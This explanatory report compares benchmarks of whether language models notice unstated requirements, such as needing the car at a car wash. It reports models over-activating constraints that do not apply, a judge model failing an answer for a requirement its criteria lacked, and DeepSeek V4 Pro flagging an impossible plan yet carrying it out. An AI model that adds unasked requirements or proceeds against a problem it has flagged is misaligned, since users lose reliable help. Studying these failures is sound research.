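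SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people without specialist knowledge scored 83.7% on average. Its introduction lists Claude Fable as the best model, at 81.9%. By September 8, 2026, two models had passed the human average, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a description of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit.

| Participant | Score |
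|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Nine people, average | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

Scores on SimpleBench rose quickly. In an earlier version of its introduction, SimpleBench reported that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and that people outperformed all 13 models tested. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, Claude Fable took first place in June 2026 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%.

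The human average is not precise enough to show that the best models are now ahead of people. Tabbit reports that nine people each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, or 225 in total. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, more than the difference between people and Claude Fable 5.1. The nine participants, all native English speakers with at least high school mathematics, may also differ from people in general.

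Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* also describes helping the models with a prompt that encourages them to perform as well as they can, whereas Tang sent each *BrainBench* question on its own. Someone typing a quick question into an assistant would not normally add such a prompt. A model with a high total score can also do poorly in one category, as Llama 4 Scout's results on HOB show. SimpleBench is therefore good evidence that the newest models handle many trick questions about as well as people do, but it does not show how well they handle presence constraints.

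### Planning tasks with hidden goals

In most of these questions, as in the car wash question, the speaker states the goal and leaves out what it requires. A user may also leave out part of the goal. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a user who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the user's checking account, which empties it and triggers overdraft fees.

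Sikes and Sreedharan tested models on formal planning problems instead of conversations. They generated 100 problems in each of five standard settings, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating planetary rovers. In each problem, a person wants a robot to achieve several goals but has told it only some of them. The person also has mistaken beliefs about the starting situation.

The model receives the stated goals, descriptions of the real and imagined situations, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It has to name all the person's goals. The plan offers clues, since someone who expects a rover to calibrate its camera for a certain target probably wants a picture of it. An answer counts as fully correct only if it includes every goal and adds no others.

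Sikes and Sreedharan tested four open-weight models of modest size: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-26B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. Many of the Mistral and Llama runs did not finish, so the results are mainly useful for comparing Qwen and Gemma. With the better of two prompts, Qwen's share of fully correct answers ranged from 12% in the satellite setting to 52% in the rover setting. Gemma's ranged from 4% to 31%. The models often found some of the hidden goals but missed others or added goals the person did not have.

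None of the models asked a clarifying question unprompted. This is weak evidence about chat assistants, because both prompts asked directly for the person's goals and told the model how to mark its final answer, so a model that followed the instructions had little reason to ask. Assistants do sometimes ask in ordinary chats, as Mistral Medium 3.5 did when Horrocks gave it the car wash question in May.

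In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered them in the role of the person. The original model then tried again to name the goals, with the answers added to the same prompt.

| Fully correct answers | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stacking blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma, rovers | 22% | 21% |
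| Qwen, stacking blocks | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen, rovers | 52% | 37% |

Asking questions helped a lot in some cases and hurt in others. It may have hurt partly because the models became more likely to add goals that the person did not have. Qwen did this in 11% of its answers when it asked no questions and 36% when it did. The simulated person was also unreliable. It sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information. A real user would probably make different mistakes, so the experiment does not show how much a good clarifying question would help in a real conversation.

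### The hardest kinds of question

Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ in which models were tested and how their questions were chosen. The order of difficulty within each benchmark is more informative.

Questions about whether an object will be where it is needed are the hardest kind in HOB and tie for hardest in *BrainBench* with questions about what is visible from a given position, which also require working out where things are. SaliTrap has no category for questions about whether an object is present, but its hardest items also depend on physical facts that the speaker does not mention, such as what a tool can hold or whether it will work in its surroundings.

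Models do better when the wording of a question points to the difficulty or when the problem is familiar. For example, a question that mentions a flat tire gives a strong reason not to recommend driving. Exponential growth, the easiest category in *BrainBench*, is the subject of many well-known puzzles, and Tang suggests that these appear often in training data.

Presence constraints were harder for some models than for others. On HOB, Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well on presence (91.1%) as on the constraint-active questions as a whole (90.9%), and Kimi K2.5 scored only about five points lower on presence than on the whole set. The gap was more than 50 points for Llama 4 Scout and nearly 40 for GPT-OSS-120B. *BrainBench*, HOB and SaliTrap tested no Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, so their results do not show whether presence constraints are still harder than other everyday questions for the newest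 models.

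## Testing understanding with pairs of questions

A model may answer "drive" to the car wash question because it inferred that the car has to be there, or just because it favors whichever option looks more cautious.

Asking a related question can separate the two explanations. In HOB, a speaker who wants to get a car washed before a road trip asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash five minutes away. In the matching question, the speaker is picking up a gift card for a friend at the same car wash. A model that recommends driving for the wash and walking for the gift card has responded to the difference, while one that recommends driving for both may not be basing its answers on whether the car needs to be there.

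The car wash question is the *active version*, in which the hidden constraint applies, and the gift card question is the *removed version*, in which it does not. Recommending driving for the gift card is an example of *over-activation*, answering as if a hidden constraint applied when it does not.

Over-activation, or applying a constraint where it doesn't hold, was common on HOB. The 14 models tested were right on 84.2% of runs when the constraint applied and 73.9% when it did not. Llama 4 Scout had a larger gap, with 80.8% when the constraint applied and 51.9% when it did not. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, with 70.6% and 87.2%, so its usual mistake was to miss constraints.

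### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

Let *p_A* be how often a model gives the constraint-respecting answer, such as "drive", to active versions. Let *p_R* be how often it gives that same answer to removed versions, where it is wrong. The model then misses constraints at a rate of 1 − *p_A* and over-activates at a rate of *p_R*. Its *selectivity* is the difference between the two probabilities:

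S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that answers both versions alike. Medical researchers use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

With equal numbers of active and removed questions, the model's overall accuracy is the average of *p_A* and 1 − *p_R*. This is its balanced accuracy:

[p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

*Active-only accuracy*, measured only on questions where the constraint applies, is simply *p_A*. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives

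p_A − (1 + S)/2 = (p_A + p_R − 1)/2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)]/2.

Active-only accuracy is therefore too high by half the difference between the over-activation rate and the rate of missed constraints. The table shows this gap for some simple strategies and for GPT-5.4, using rounded results from a July 2026 test.

| Strategy or model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Active-only minus balanced |
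|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "drive" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always "walk" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 | +0.115 |

The model that always answers "drive" has perfect active-only accuracy but does no better than chance across both versions. GPT-5.4 missed 8.4% of constraints and over-activated 30.6% of the time, and half the difference between these rates is the published gap of 0.111.

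The gap can also be negative. On HOB, GPT-OSS-120B missed 29.4% of constraints and over-activated 12.8% of the time, so its active-only accuracy was about eight points too low.

### How Li and colleagues built CORE-100

HOB's pairs are too loosely matched to measure selectivity well. The gift card question also leaves out the road trip and adds a friend's birthday, and any of these changes could affect a model's answer. In a sample of 100 HOB pairs, the two versions differed in length by 10 words on average.

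Li and colleagues therefore rebuilt the scenarios as CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in English. The two versions of each scenario differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. The speaker's goal and the two options stay the same. In the car wash scenario, the changed fact might be that the car is already there. Only four of the 100 HOB pairs would have met CORE-100's limits on length and similarity.

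Twenty trained annotators checked which answers people prefer. Five of them rated each version of a scenario, and none saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five chose the intended action in each version. Two other annotators had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

Of 141 candidate scenarios, 41 did not make the final set. Some depended on facts that were less certain than Li and colleagues had assumed. For example, many jewelry stores do replace watch batteries, and household bleach can be used in a swimming pool. Another depended on post office appointment rules for passports, which the raters evidently did not know.

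The rejected scenarios include A1-001, HOB's own car wash question. It failed validation even after a rewrite, so CORE-100 apparently leaves out the scenario that prompted the research. The record does not show whether the raters disagreed about the active version or the removed one. If they were like Rapidata's respondents, 71.5% of whom chose driving, they could easily have disagreed about the active version. At that rate, at least four of five raters would choose driving only about 56% of the time.

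Li and colleagues fixed their analysis plan and code in advance and registered them on July 10, 2026. They later logged five amendments, one of which lowered the required average naturalness rating from 4 out of 5 to 3, so some questions may sound artificial. They drafted the texts with Claude, and this could in principle have favored the two Claude models in the test.

Ten models then answered each question seven times in July 2026, with no system prompt and default reasoning settings. Each question was a forced choice, and a simple program scored the answers. Besides the active and removed versions, the models answered a version that stated the constraint outright and another that added an irrelevant clause of similar length.

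### What the pairs changed

The table lists the models in order of selectivity. The raters' figures come from the ratings that Li and colleagues used to select the pairs.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by active-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2 (tied) |
| *Human raters* | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 |
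| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2 (tied) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 |

All ten models wrongly applied an inactive constraint more often than they missed an active one, so measuring accuracy only on questions with an active constraint overstated how well every model did. The overstatement ranged from about 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.11 for GPT-5.4. Leaving out the 17 scenarios that had appeared in a pilot study barely changed this range.

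Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it ranked first by active-only accuracy. It ranked fourth by selectivity because it also gave the constraint-respecting answer to 18% of the versions with the constraint removed. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth by active-only accuracy to second by selectivity.

Li and colleagues also compared each model's most common answers to the two versions of a scenario. GPT-5.4 was right on both versions in 63 of the 100 scenarios, gave the cautious answer to both in 29, and followed the cue in both in eight. Across all ten models, answers that changed between versions changed in the right direction with one exception, in which the model got both versions wrong.

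Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes were also very stable. Across all four versions of the scenarios, it answered 95.0% of questions correctly on at least five of seven runs, and the same share correctly on all seven. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share fell from 96.5% for at least five correct runs to 91.8% for all seven. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model in the test, and asking it again would rarely have corrected its over-activation.

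Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but its lead of 0.009 is well within the margin of error on its score, which is about 0.06 with 100 scenarios. The comparison also favors the raters, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed about each version. This guaranteed the raters, but not the models, a selectivity of at least 0.6 on every pair. A new group of people would probably score lower, so more of the models may match people than the table suggests.

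Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, although one is often more serious than the other. Driving to the car wash for a gift card is only an unnecessary car trip, but someone who walks there without the car can't get it washed. If missing a constraint were more than about ten times as serious as over-activation, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a better choice than DeepSeek V4 Pro. That threshold is rough, because DeepSeek V4 Pro missed constraints in only about five of 700 answers.

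### Presence constraints are still the hardest

A model can score low on pairs because it misses constraints or because of over-activation. The results by type of constraint distinguish these two causes. The figures are averages over the ten models.

| Hidden constraint | Scenarios | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 16 | 0.729 | 0.188 | 0.540 |
| Capability | 22 | 0.923 | 0.206 | 0.718 |
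| Procedural | 17 | 0.997 | 0.280 | 0.717 |
| Validity | 21 | 0.995 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| Scope | 24 | 0.996 | 0.214 | 0.782 |

The models wrongly applied presence constraints about as often as the other types, but missed them far more often. In one version where the constraint applies, the speaker wants to have tires fitted across the street. The car has to be there, but on average the models recommended driving only 46% of the time.

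Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a presence constraint, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 missed only 4%. GPT-5.4 recognized 47% of presence constraints and 100% of every other type, so all its misses came from these 16 scenarios. Llama 4 Scout recognized only 28%. Li and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory, and 16 scenarios are too few for precise estimates. But the pattern matches HOB's and is too large to be due to chance alone.

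Most errors disappeared when the question stated the constraint. All ten models then answered correctly at least 95% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from about 80% to 97%. Adding an irrelevant clause instead changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, so extra text does not explain the improvement. The models could use the constraint when it was stated, but some often failed to supply it themselves.

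### When a judge model is told the constraint

Researchers often use another model to grade free-form replies. Li and colleagues tested how well this works on CORE-100. They took 480 answers that their program had already scored, 120 from each of the four versions, and had GPT-5.4 grade them under two sets of instructions.

One set followed HOB's grading method and described the hidden constraint. For removed versions, the description still came from the active version, so it described a constraint that no longer applied. The other set was worded neutrally to suit every version.

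With the neutral instructions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 480 answers. With the constraint description, it agreed on only 25 of the 120 answers to removed versions, but on every answer to the other three versions. It marked 119 of the 120 answers to removed versions wrong, whatever they recommended, including 95 of the 96 that the program marked correct.

A judge that rejected nearly all of a careful model's correct answers on removed versions would make the model look as if it always gave the cautious answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right on 88% of removed versions, but with such a judge its measured over-activation would be close to 100% and its selectivity close to zero.

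HOB's published scores should not have had the same problem, because its judge received a note that the constraint had been removed. Even so, the two human graders agreed with the judge least often on versions without the constraint. One agreed on 87% of them and the other on 75%, compared with 89% or more on other questions.

An earlier study shows how much results can depend on the way researchers collect and score answers. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues collected answers to an earlier set of 100 scenarios in May 2026 and graded them with Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.4 had similar accuracy on active versions (82%) and removed ones (79%), but on CORE-100 in July, the figures were 92% and 69%. GPT-OSS-120B missed constraints more often than it over-activated in May, but the reverse was true in July.

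These differences are more likely to come from the rewritten scenarios and the forced choice than from the judge. A judge that wrongly failed answers to removed versions cannot explain them, because it would have lowered the May scores on those versions, and those scores were higher than in July. The May study also found that several prompts greatly increased over-activation, but this effect mostly disappeared on CORE-100.

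*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judge models wrong reference answers and found that they often ignored the reference and relied on what they had learned in training. GPT-5.4 seems to have made nearly the opposite mistake on CORE-100, by giving too much weight to the information it received. In both cases, the judges graded poorly when they had conflicting information.

Judges can also be too strict when they have incomplete information. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that people considered correct but that did not match the reference answers. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had relevant facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judges adding requirements. In one case, Claude Opus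 4.7 failed an answer for not explicitly calling a software filter a necessary safeguard, though the grading criteria did not require this.

Anyone who uses a model to grade free-form answers should therefore check it separately on each type of question, using answers that people have already marked right or wrong. They should also check that any background information the model receives is true of the particular question it is grading. Overall agreement can be high even when the model grades one type of question badly. On CORE-100, the faulty instructions produced 80% agreement overall but only 21% on removed versions.

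### DeepSeek V4 Pro's opposite results on two tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on CORE-100 but tenth of 12 models on SaliTrap, where it avoided only 14.4% of traps. Wu and colleagues ran all 1,145 SaliTrap items on it again and it scored 13.4%, so the low score was probably not due to chance. The four models tested on both ranked in almost the opposite order on SaliTrap as on CORE-100.

| Model | CORE-100 selectivity | CORE-100 over-activation | SaliTrap traps avoided | SaliTrap problems noticed |
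|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 12% | 14.4% | about 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | 12% | 23.8% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 18% | 44.5% | about 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 31% | 41.2% | about 71% |

The answer format explains part of the contrast. In CORE-100, a model chooses between two actions, whereas in SaliTrap it must object to a plan and decline to carry it out. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the problem early but complied anyway on 33.2% of the items. A model can't make that mistake when it only has to choose between walking and driving.

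The models' results are closer together if we count every item on which a model noticed the problem, as in the last column. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from 30 points to about 13. But the two DeepSeek models still come last, so compliance doesn't fully explain the differences.

The two studies also selected their questions differently. Li and colleagues removed scenarios on which people disagreed, and several models got nearly all the active versions right. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that caused failures.

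That choice does not readily explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's low rank, because it was not one of the four models Wu and colleagues used to select the items. DeepSeek R1 was one of them, though, and models from the same developer may share weaknesses, so the selection might still have lowered V4 Pro's rank indirectly. Language is not an obvious cause either, because the items were originally in Chinese and DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

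Another possible reason is that SaliTrap has no removed versions. Every item contains an impossible plan, so being quick to object helps a model's score and never hurts it. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 over-activated more often than the two DeepSeek models, and they also avoided more traps on SaliTrap. The same readiness to see a problem could have lowered their selectivity on CORE-100 and raised their scores on SaliTrap. Four models are too few to establish this, and the two tests measure different kinds of caution.

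Wu and colleagues could test this by adding versions of their items in which the task is possible. In the sand question, for example, the worker could carry the sand in a bucket instead of a funnel, and the right response would be to work out the number of trips. A model that still objected would lose credit, as it does on CORE-100. Li and colleagues could ask their questions without listing two options, to see whether DeepSeek V4 Pro still mentions the hidden constraint when it has to write its own advice. Neither CORE-100 nor SaliTrap included Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, so the comparison applies only to older models.

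## Prompts that change the answer

A few lines of instructions can turn a model that always recommends walking to the car wash into one that nearly always recommends driving. Most researchers have tried their prompts only on questions where a hidden constraint applies, so it is hard to tell whether such a prompt helps the model notice these constraints or only makes it more cautious.

### Writing down the task first

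In February 2026, Jo's interview-coaching product answered "drive" to the 100-meter question when other assistants were answering "walk". To find out which of the several layers in the product's instructions caused this, Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question with six different system prompts, one of them empty, and ran each 20 times.

| Contents of the system prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
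|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Role | 0 |
| Role and facts | 6 |
| Role and format | 17 |
| Role, format and facts | 19 |
| Role, format, facts and background | 20 |

The model's role was expert adviser. The format, called STAR, had it work through the Situation, Task, Action and Result, a method job candidates use to structure interview answers. The facts were that the user, Sarah, was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The background was that the car needed a wash after a road trip.

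Sonnet 4.5 failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 runs, even though the facts rule out the car already being at the car wash. Ambiguity about the car's location was therefore not this model's main difficulty.

Jo attributes STAR's success to the Task step, which makes the model write down what has to be achieved before it recommends anything. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, it bases the rest of the reply on text in which the car has to move. Walking still looks reasonable if the stated task is to get the user there. The car was the main subject of the Task line in all 17 correct replies, while the line was about the person in the other three.

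This match does not prove that the Task line caused the answer. A model that already leans toward driving may also be more likely to write about the car. Jo could have checked by writing the Task line for the model, sometimes about the car and sometimes about the person, and letting it continue. Jo also did not try a plain instruction to think step by step, so STAR may have worked no better than any other prompt that makes the model write before answering.

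Jo attributes a further 10 percentage points to the facts and 5 to the background, and calls both necessary for perfect reliability. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to support these claims. If two prompts were equally good, a gap at least as large as 17 versus 20 correct answers would arise by chance about 23% of the time. The gap between 17 correct answers with the format and 6 with the facts is much too large to be likely by chance.

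Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, Wang repeated five of Jo's six conditions on Qwen3-14B and found almost the reverse. The model was right in 15 of 20 runs with no prompt, 5 with the role, 4 with the role and format, 16 with the role and facts, and all 20 with everything combined. Its thinking mode was on, so it already reasoned before answering and had less to gain from a format that asks for reasoning. That does not explain why the expert role alone lowered accuracy so much.

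The post lists Qwen3-14B as an author, and its counts are more trustworthy than its explanations. For example, Wang reports that without a prompt, the model stated in its reasoning that the car must be at the car wash only 5% of the time, although 75% of its answers were correct.

### The same format inside a long prompt

Jo tried three prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, all containing the STAR steps. The short prompt, of about ten lines, scored 100%, including in the larger check of 100 runs. The other two used the coaching product's own prompt of more than 60 lines, each with a different user profile, and scored 0% and 30%.

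The 100 correct answers do not show that the format was responsible, because Jo never tested Sonnet 4.6 without added instructions, and it might have been right anyway. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks reports that on May 3 Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving with no added instructions. However, that was one run in Anthropic's chat product, in a mode where the model decides how much to reason, whereas Jo had switched thinking off. Jo also concludes that newer models benefit more from structured reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 with the same ten-line prompt, but it may have improved just as much without one.

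Jo blames the long prompt's failure on the order of the reply. The prompt told the model to "lead with specifics" and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers. In Jo's view, such instructions push a model to give its conclusion before the STAR steps can influence it. Jo's main example is a reply to the 50-meter question in a separate manual test. The reply opened with "Short answer: Walk," went through the four steps, noted that the user has to drive the car there because the car is what is getting washed, and ended by advising the user to drive.

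The reply first recommended walking and then reversed itself, so its first line did not stop the model from reasoning correctly. Jo calls the text after the opening a rationalization of an answer the model had already committed to, but a rationalization would have defended walking. The first line would still mislead a user who read no further, which is a real risk in a product that displays answers during a live interview.

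The counted runs fit Jo's explanation less well than this example does. If Sonnet 4.6 had usually given its conclusion first and then reasoned correctly, most of its wrong replies would have mentioned that the car has to be there. Jo's scoring program found this in none of the 20 replies for one profile and seven of the 20 for the other, and two of those seven recommended driving. So at most five of the 34 unsuccessful replies followed the pattern of the example. In the others, the model apparently never reached the constraint, perhaps because four steps are hard to fit into 60 words.

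The long prompt also differed from the short one in other ways. It cast the model as a job candidate, described that candidate's projects and required exact figures. The version Jo published contains no explicit instruction to give the conclusion first. Jo did not remove its instructions one at a time, or add a line such as "give your recommendation first" to the ten-line prompt, which would have tested the explanation directly. Jo cites some independent support from Tam and colleagues (2024), who found that strict output formats lowered reasoning performance by 10% to 30%, possibly because a format can force a model to fill in its answer before it has finished reasoning.

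In the follow-up, Jo could not reproduce the product's original "drive" answer, which had started the research. Jo now thinks it probably came from the user profile, not from STAR.

### Warning a model that a plan may be impossible

Wu and colleagues tried three short instructions on SaliTrap, their set of 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work. They tested GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, placing each instruction before the request.

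| Added instruction | GLM-5.1: avoided the trap | GLM-5.1: never raised the problem | DeepSeek V4 Pro: avoided the trap | DeepSeek V4 Pro: never raised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the task's basic requirements | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a one-sentence verdict on whether the premise holds, and continue only if it does | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
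| Beware that the question may contain a hidden impossible premise | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

Every instruction helped both models, and the open-ended check helped most. Even with that check, GLM-5.1 fell for more than four in ten traps and DeepSeek V4 Pro for more than half.

The instructions did more to make the models mention problems than to make them act on them. When GLM-5.1 had to give a verdict first, it did the task without objection on only 0.2% of items, but it avoided the trap on only 43.8%. On most of the rest, it must have flagged the problem and then carried out the task anyway, despite the instruction to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest that a rigid format can produce a perfunctory verdict that the model then does not follow.

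Wu and colleagues conclude that light prompting can largely correct the failure. SaliTrap cannot fully support this because it has no sensible requests, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would lose no credit. Wu and colleagues also kept SaliTrap's items because models had failed them, so the same instructions would have fewer failures to correct in ordinary use.

### How suspicion can raise a score

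A prompt may push a model toward the cautious answer whether or not a hidden constraint applies. The table shows what would happen to two invented models if a prompt added 1.5 to the log-odds of the cautious answer on every question. Selectivity is the difference between the two percentages, written as a fraction.

| Invented model | Cautious answer when the constraint applies | Cautious answer when it does not | Selectivity |
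|---|---|---|---|
| Usually notices constraints, before the prompt | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Usually notices constraints, after the prompt | 91% | 53% | 0.38 |
| Usually misses constraints, before the prompt | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Usually misses constraints, after the prompt | 66% | 19% | 0.47 |

The model that usually notices constraints would become worse at telling whether a question has an active constraint, because it would now be wrong on more than half of the questions without one. Its score would still rise by 21 points on a test made up only of questions with an active constraint. The same push toward assuming a constraint would be a real improvement for the model that usually misses constraints, so its value depends on which mistake a model tends to make.

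Without a prompt, Sonnet 4.5 was an extreme case of a model that misses the constraint in the car wash question, so any push toward driving could have improved its answers a lot. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.5 with the STAR prompt on whether to walk to the same car wash for a gift card. All 100 of Sonnet 4.6's replies in the larger check mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, which is some evidence that STAR does more than create a general preference for driving.

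### Testing prompts on matched pairs

In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested three instructions on CORE-100, whose 100 scenarios each have one version with a hidden constraint and one without. Before each question, they asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. Four models answered every question seven times with each instruction. The table shows how much each instruction changed the models' selectivity.

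| Model | Think step by step | List necessary conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Half of the 12 changes were for the worse. Even if none of the instructions had any effect, 12 independent comparisons would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. After Li and colleagues corrected for this, only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 from breaking down the goal remained significant. DeepSeek R1 was already one of the most selective models, so it had little need for improvement.

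Asking GPT-5.4 for the necessary conditions raised its accuracy by only 0.004 where a constraint applied, even though this prompt seems well suited to the car wash question, where one necessary condition is that the car is there. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to a score that was already close to the maximum, but GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the presence constraints, and the gain amounts to only about 2.5 percentage points on those 16 scenarios. Its over-activation rate also rose by 0.049.

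The same instruction had seemed to work on HOB, Li and colleagues' earlier, less tightly matched benchmark. There they scored each model by the share of questions it answered correctly on all ten runs.

| Model | All 500 questions | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
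| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

Llama 4 Scout's total rose by nearly seven points even though the model got worse at the questions the instruction was meant to help with. The instruction made it less cautious, and its gains on questions without a constraint outweighed its losses on questions with one.

GPT-5.4's result is harder to explain because the model improved on both kinds of HOB question, so splitting the score would not have revealed a problem. One possible reason is that a prompt can raise a model's HOB score by making its answers vary less from run to run. The two tests also differ in their questions, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences.

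CORE-100's format also limits what can be concluded from its results. Each reply had to begin with the chosen option, so any visible reasoning came after the answer. An instruction to think first could help only if the model reasoned separately before replying, as DeepSeek R1 does. The test is therefore weak evidence against asking an assistant in an ordinary chat to explain its reasoning before it gives advice.

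Li and colleagues also tried a more pointed instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable and to ask whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They analyzed this instruction separately because it hints at what the test measures. DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed when a constraint applied, but its over-activation rate rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. It was answering as if the imagined obstacle were real. This problem would not have shown up on a benchmark that lacked versions of the questions with the constraint removed.

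### What a user can do

The evidence for any advice to users comes from prompt tests on older models. None of the tests included Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, which may need less help or respond differently.

Stating the goal and where things are is the safest step, since accurate information is unlikely to make an assistant overly suspicious, but how much it helps varies. Adding facts about Sarah and her car to the expert role raised the number of correct answers out of 20 from zero to six for Sonnet 4.5 and from five to 16 for Qwen3-14B. Stating the requirement itself works much better, as the CORE-100 results showed, but telling an assistant that the car has to be at the car wash gives away the answer. Stating requirements is more useful in longer requests, where the user knows the plan's constraints and the assistant has to work out the rest.

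Asking for reasons before the conclusion has mixed support. It fits the way models produce text, and Sonnet 4.5 went from never being right to 17 correct runs out of 20 when it had to write out the task first. The same format did not help Qwen3-14B, which was already using its thinking mode. A user can ask the assistant to state what has to be true for the plan to work before recommending anything. This takes little effort, but GPT-5.4's results on CORE-100 suggest that it can also lead a model to list obstacles that don't exist, so the user should check whether the conditions really apply. A request for a very short answer may leave no room for this reasoning.

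Challenging a doubtful answer in the same conversation can work very well. When Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases with no system prompt, but in only two of three with STAR. Jo suggests that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon, but three cases are too few to show this. The more serious limitation is that Jo's question identifies the mistake, so a user who can ask it does not need the assistant's correction. Jo did not test a neutral question such as "Are you sure?"

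Asking a question again in a new conversation can show whether an assistant's answers vary, which is a good reason to look more closely, but it is a poor way to catch a mistake the assistant makes consistently. In the ten-run test that Wunderlich reported, most models were wrong every time. If those results reflect each model's true success rate, a second run would have contradicted a wrong first answer only about 6% of the time, so two matching answers are little reassurance that the assistant is right.

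## Pattern-based and deliberate reasoning

Tests with thinking mode on and off only partly support Chris Hay, who told IBM that the more tokens a model can spend on the problem, the more likely it is to get the answer. It is natural to expect longer reasoning to correct "walk", which looks like an answer someone gives before thinking the question through.

### Fast and slow thinking in people

Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, effortless, associative thinking from slow, deliberate thinking that depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Keith Stanovich and Richard West called these System 1 and System 2 in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman made the names famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In a common version of the theory, System 1 produces an answer and System 2 accepts or corrects it.

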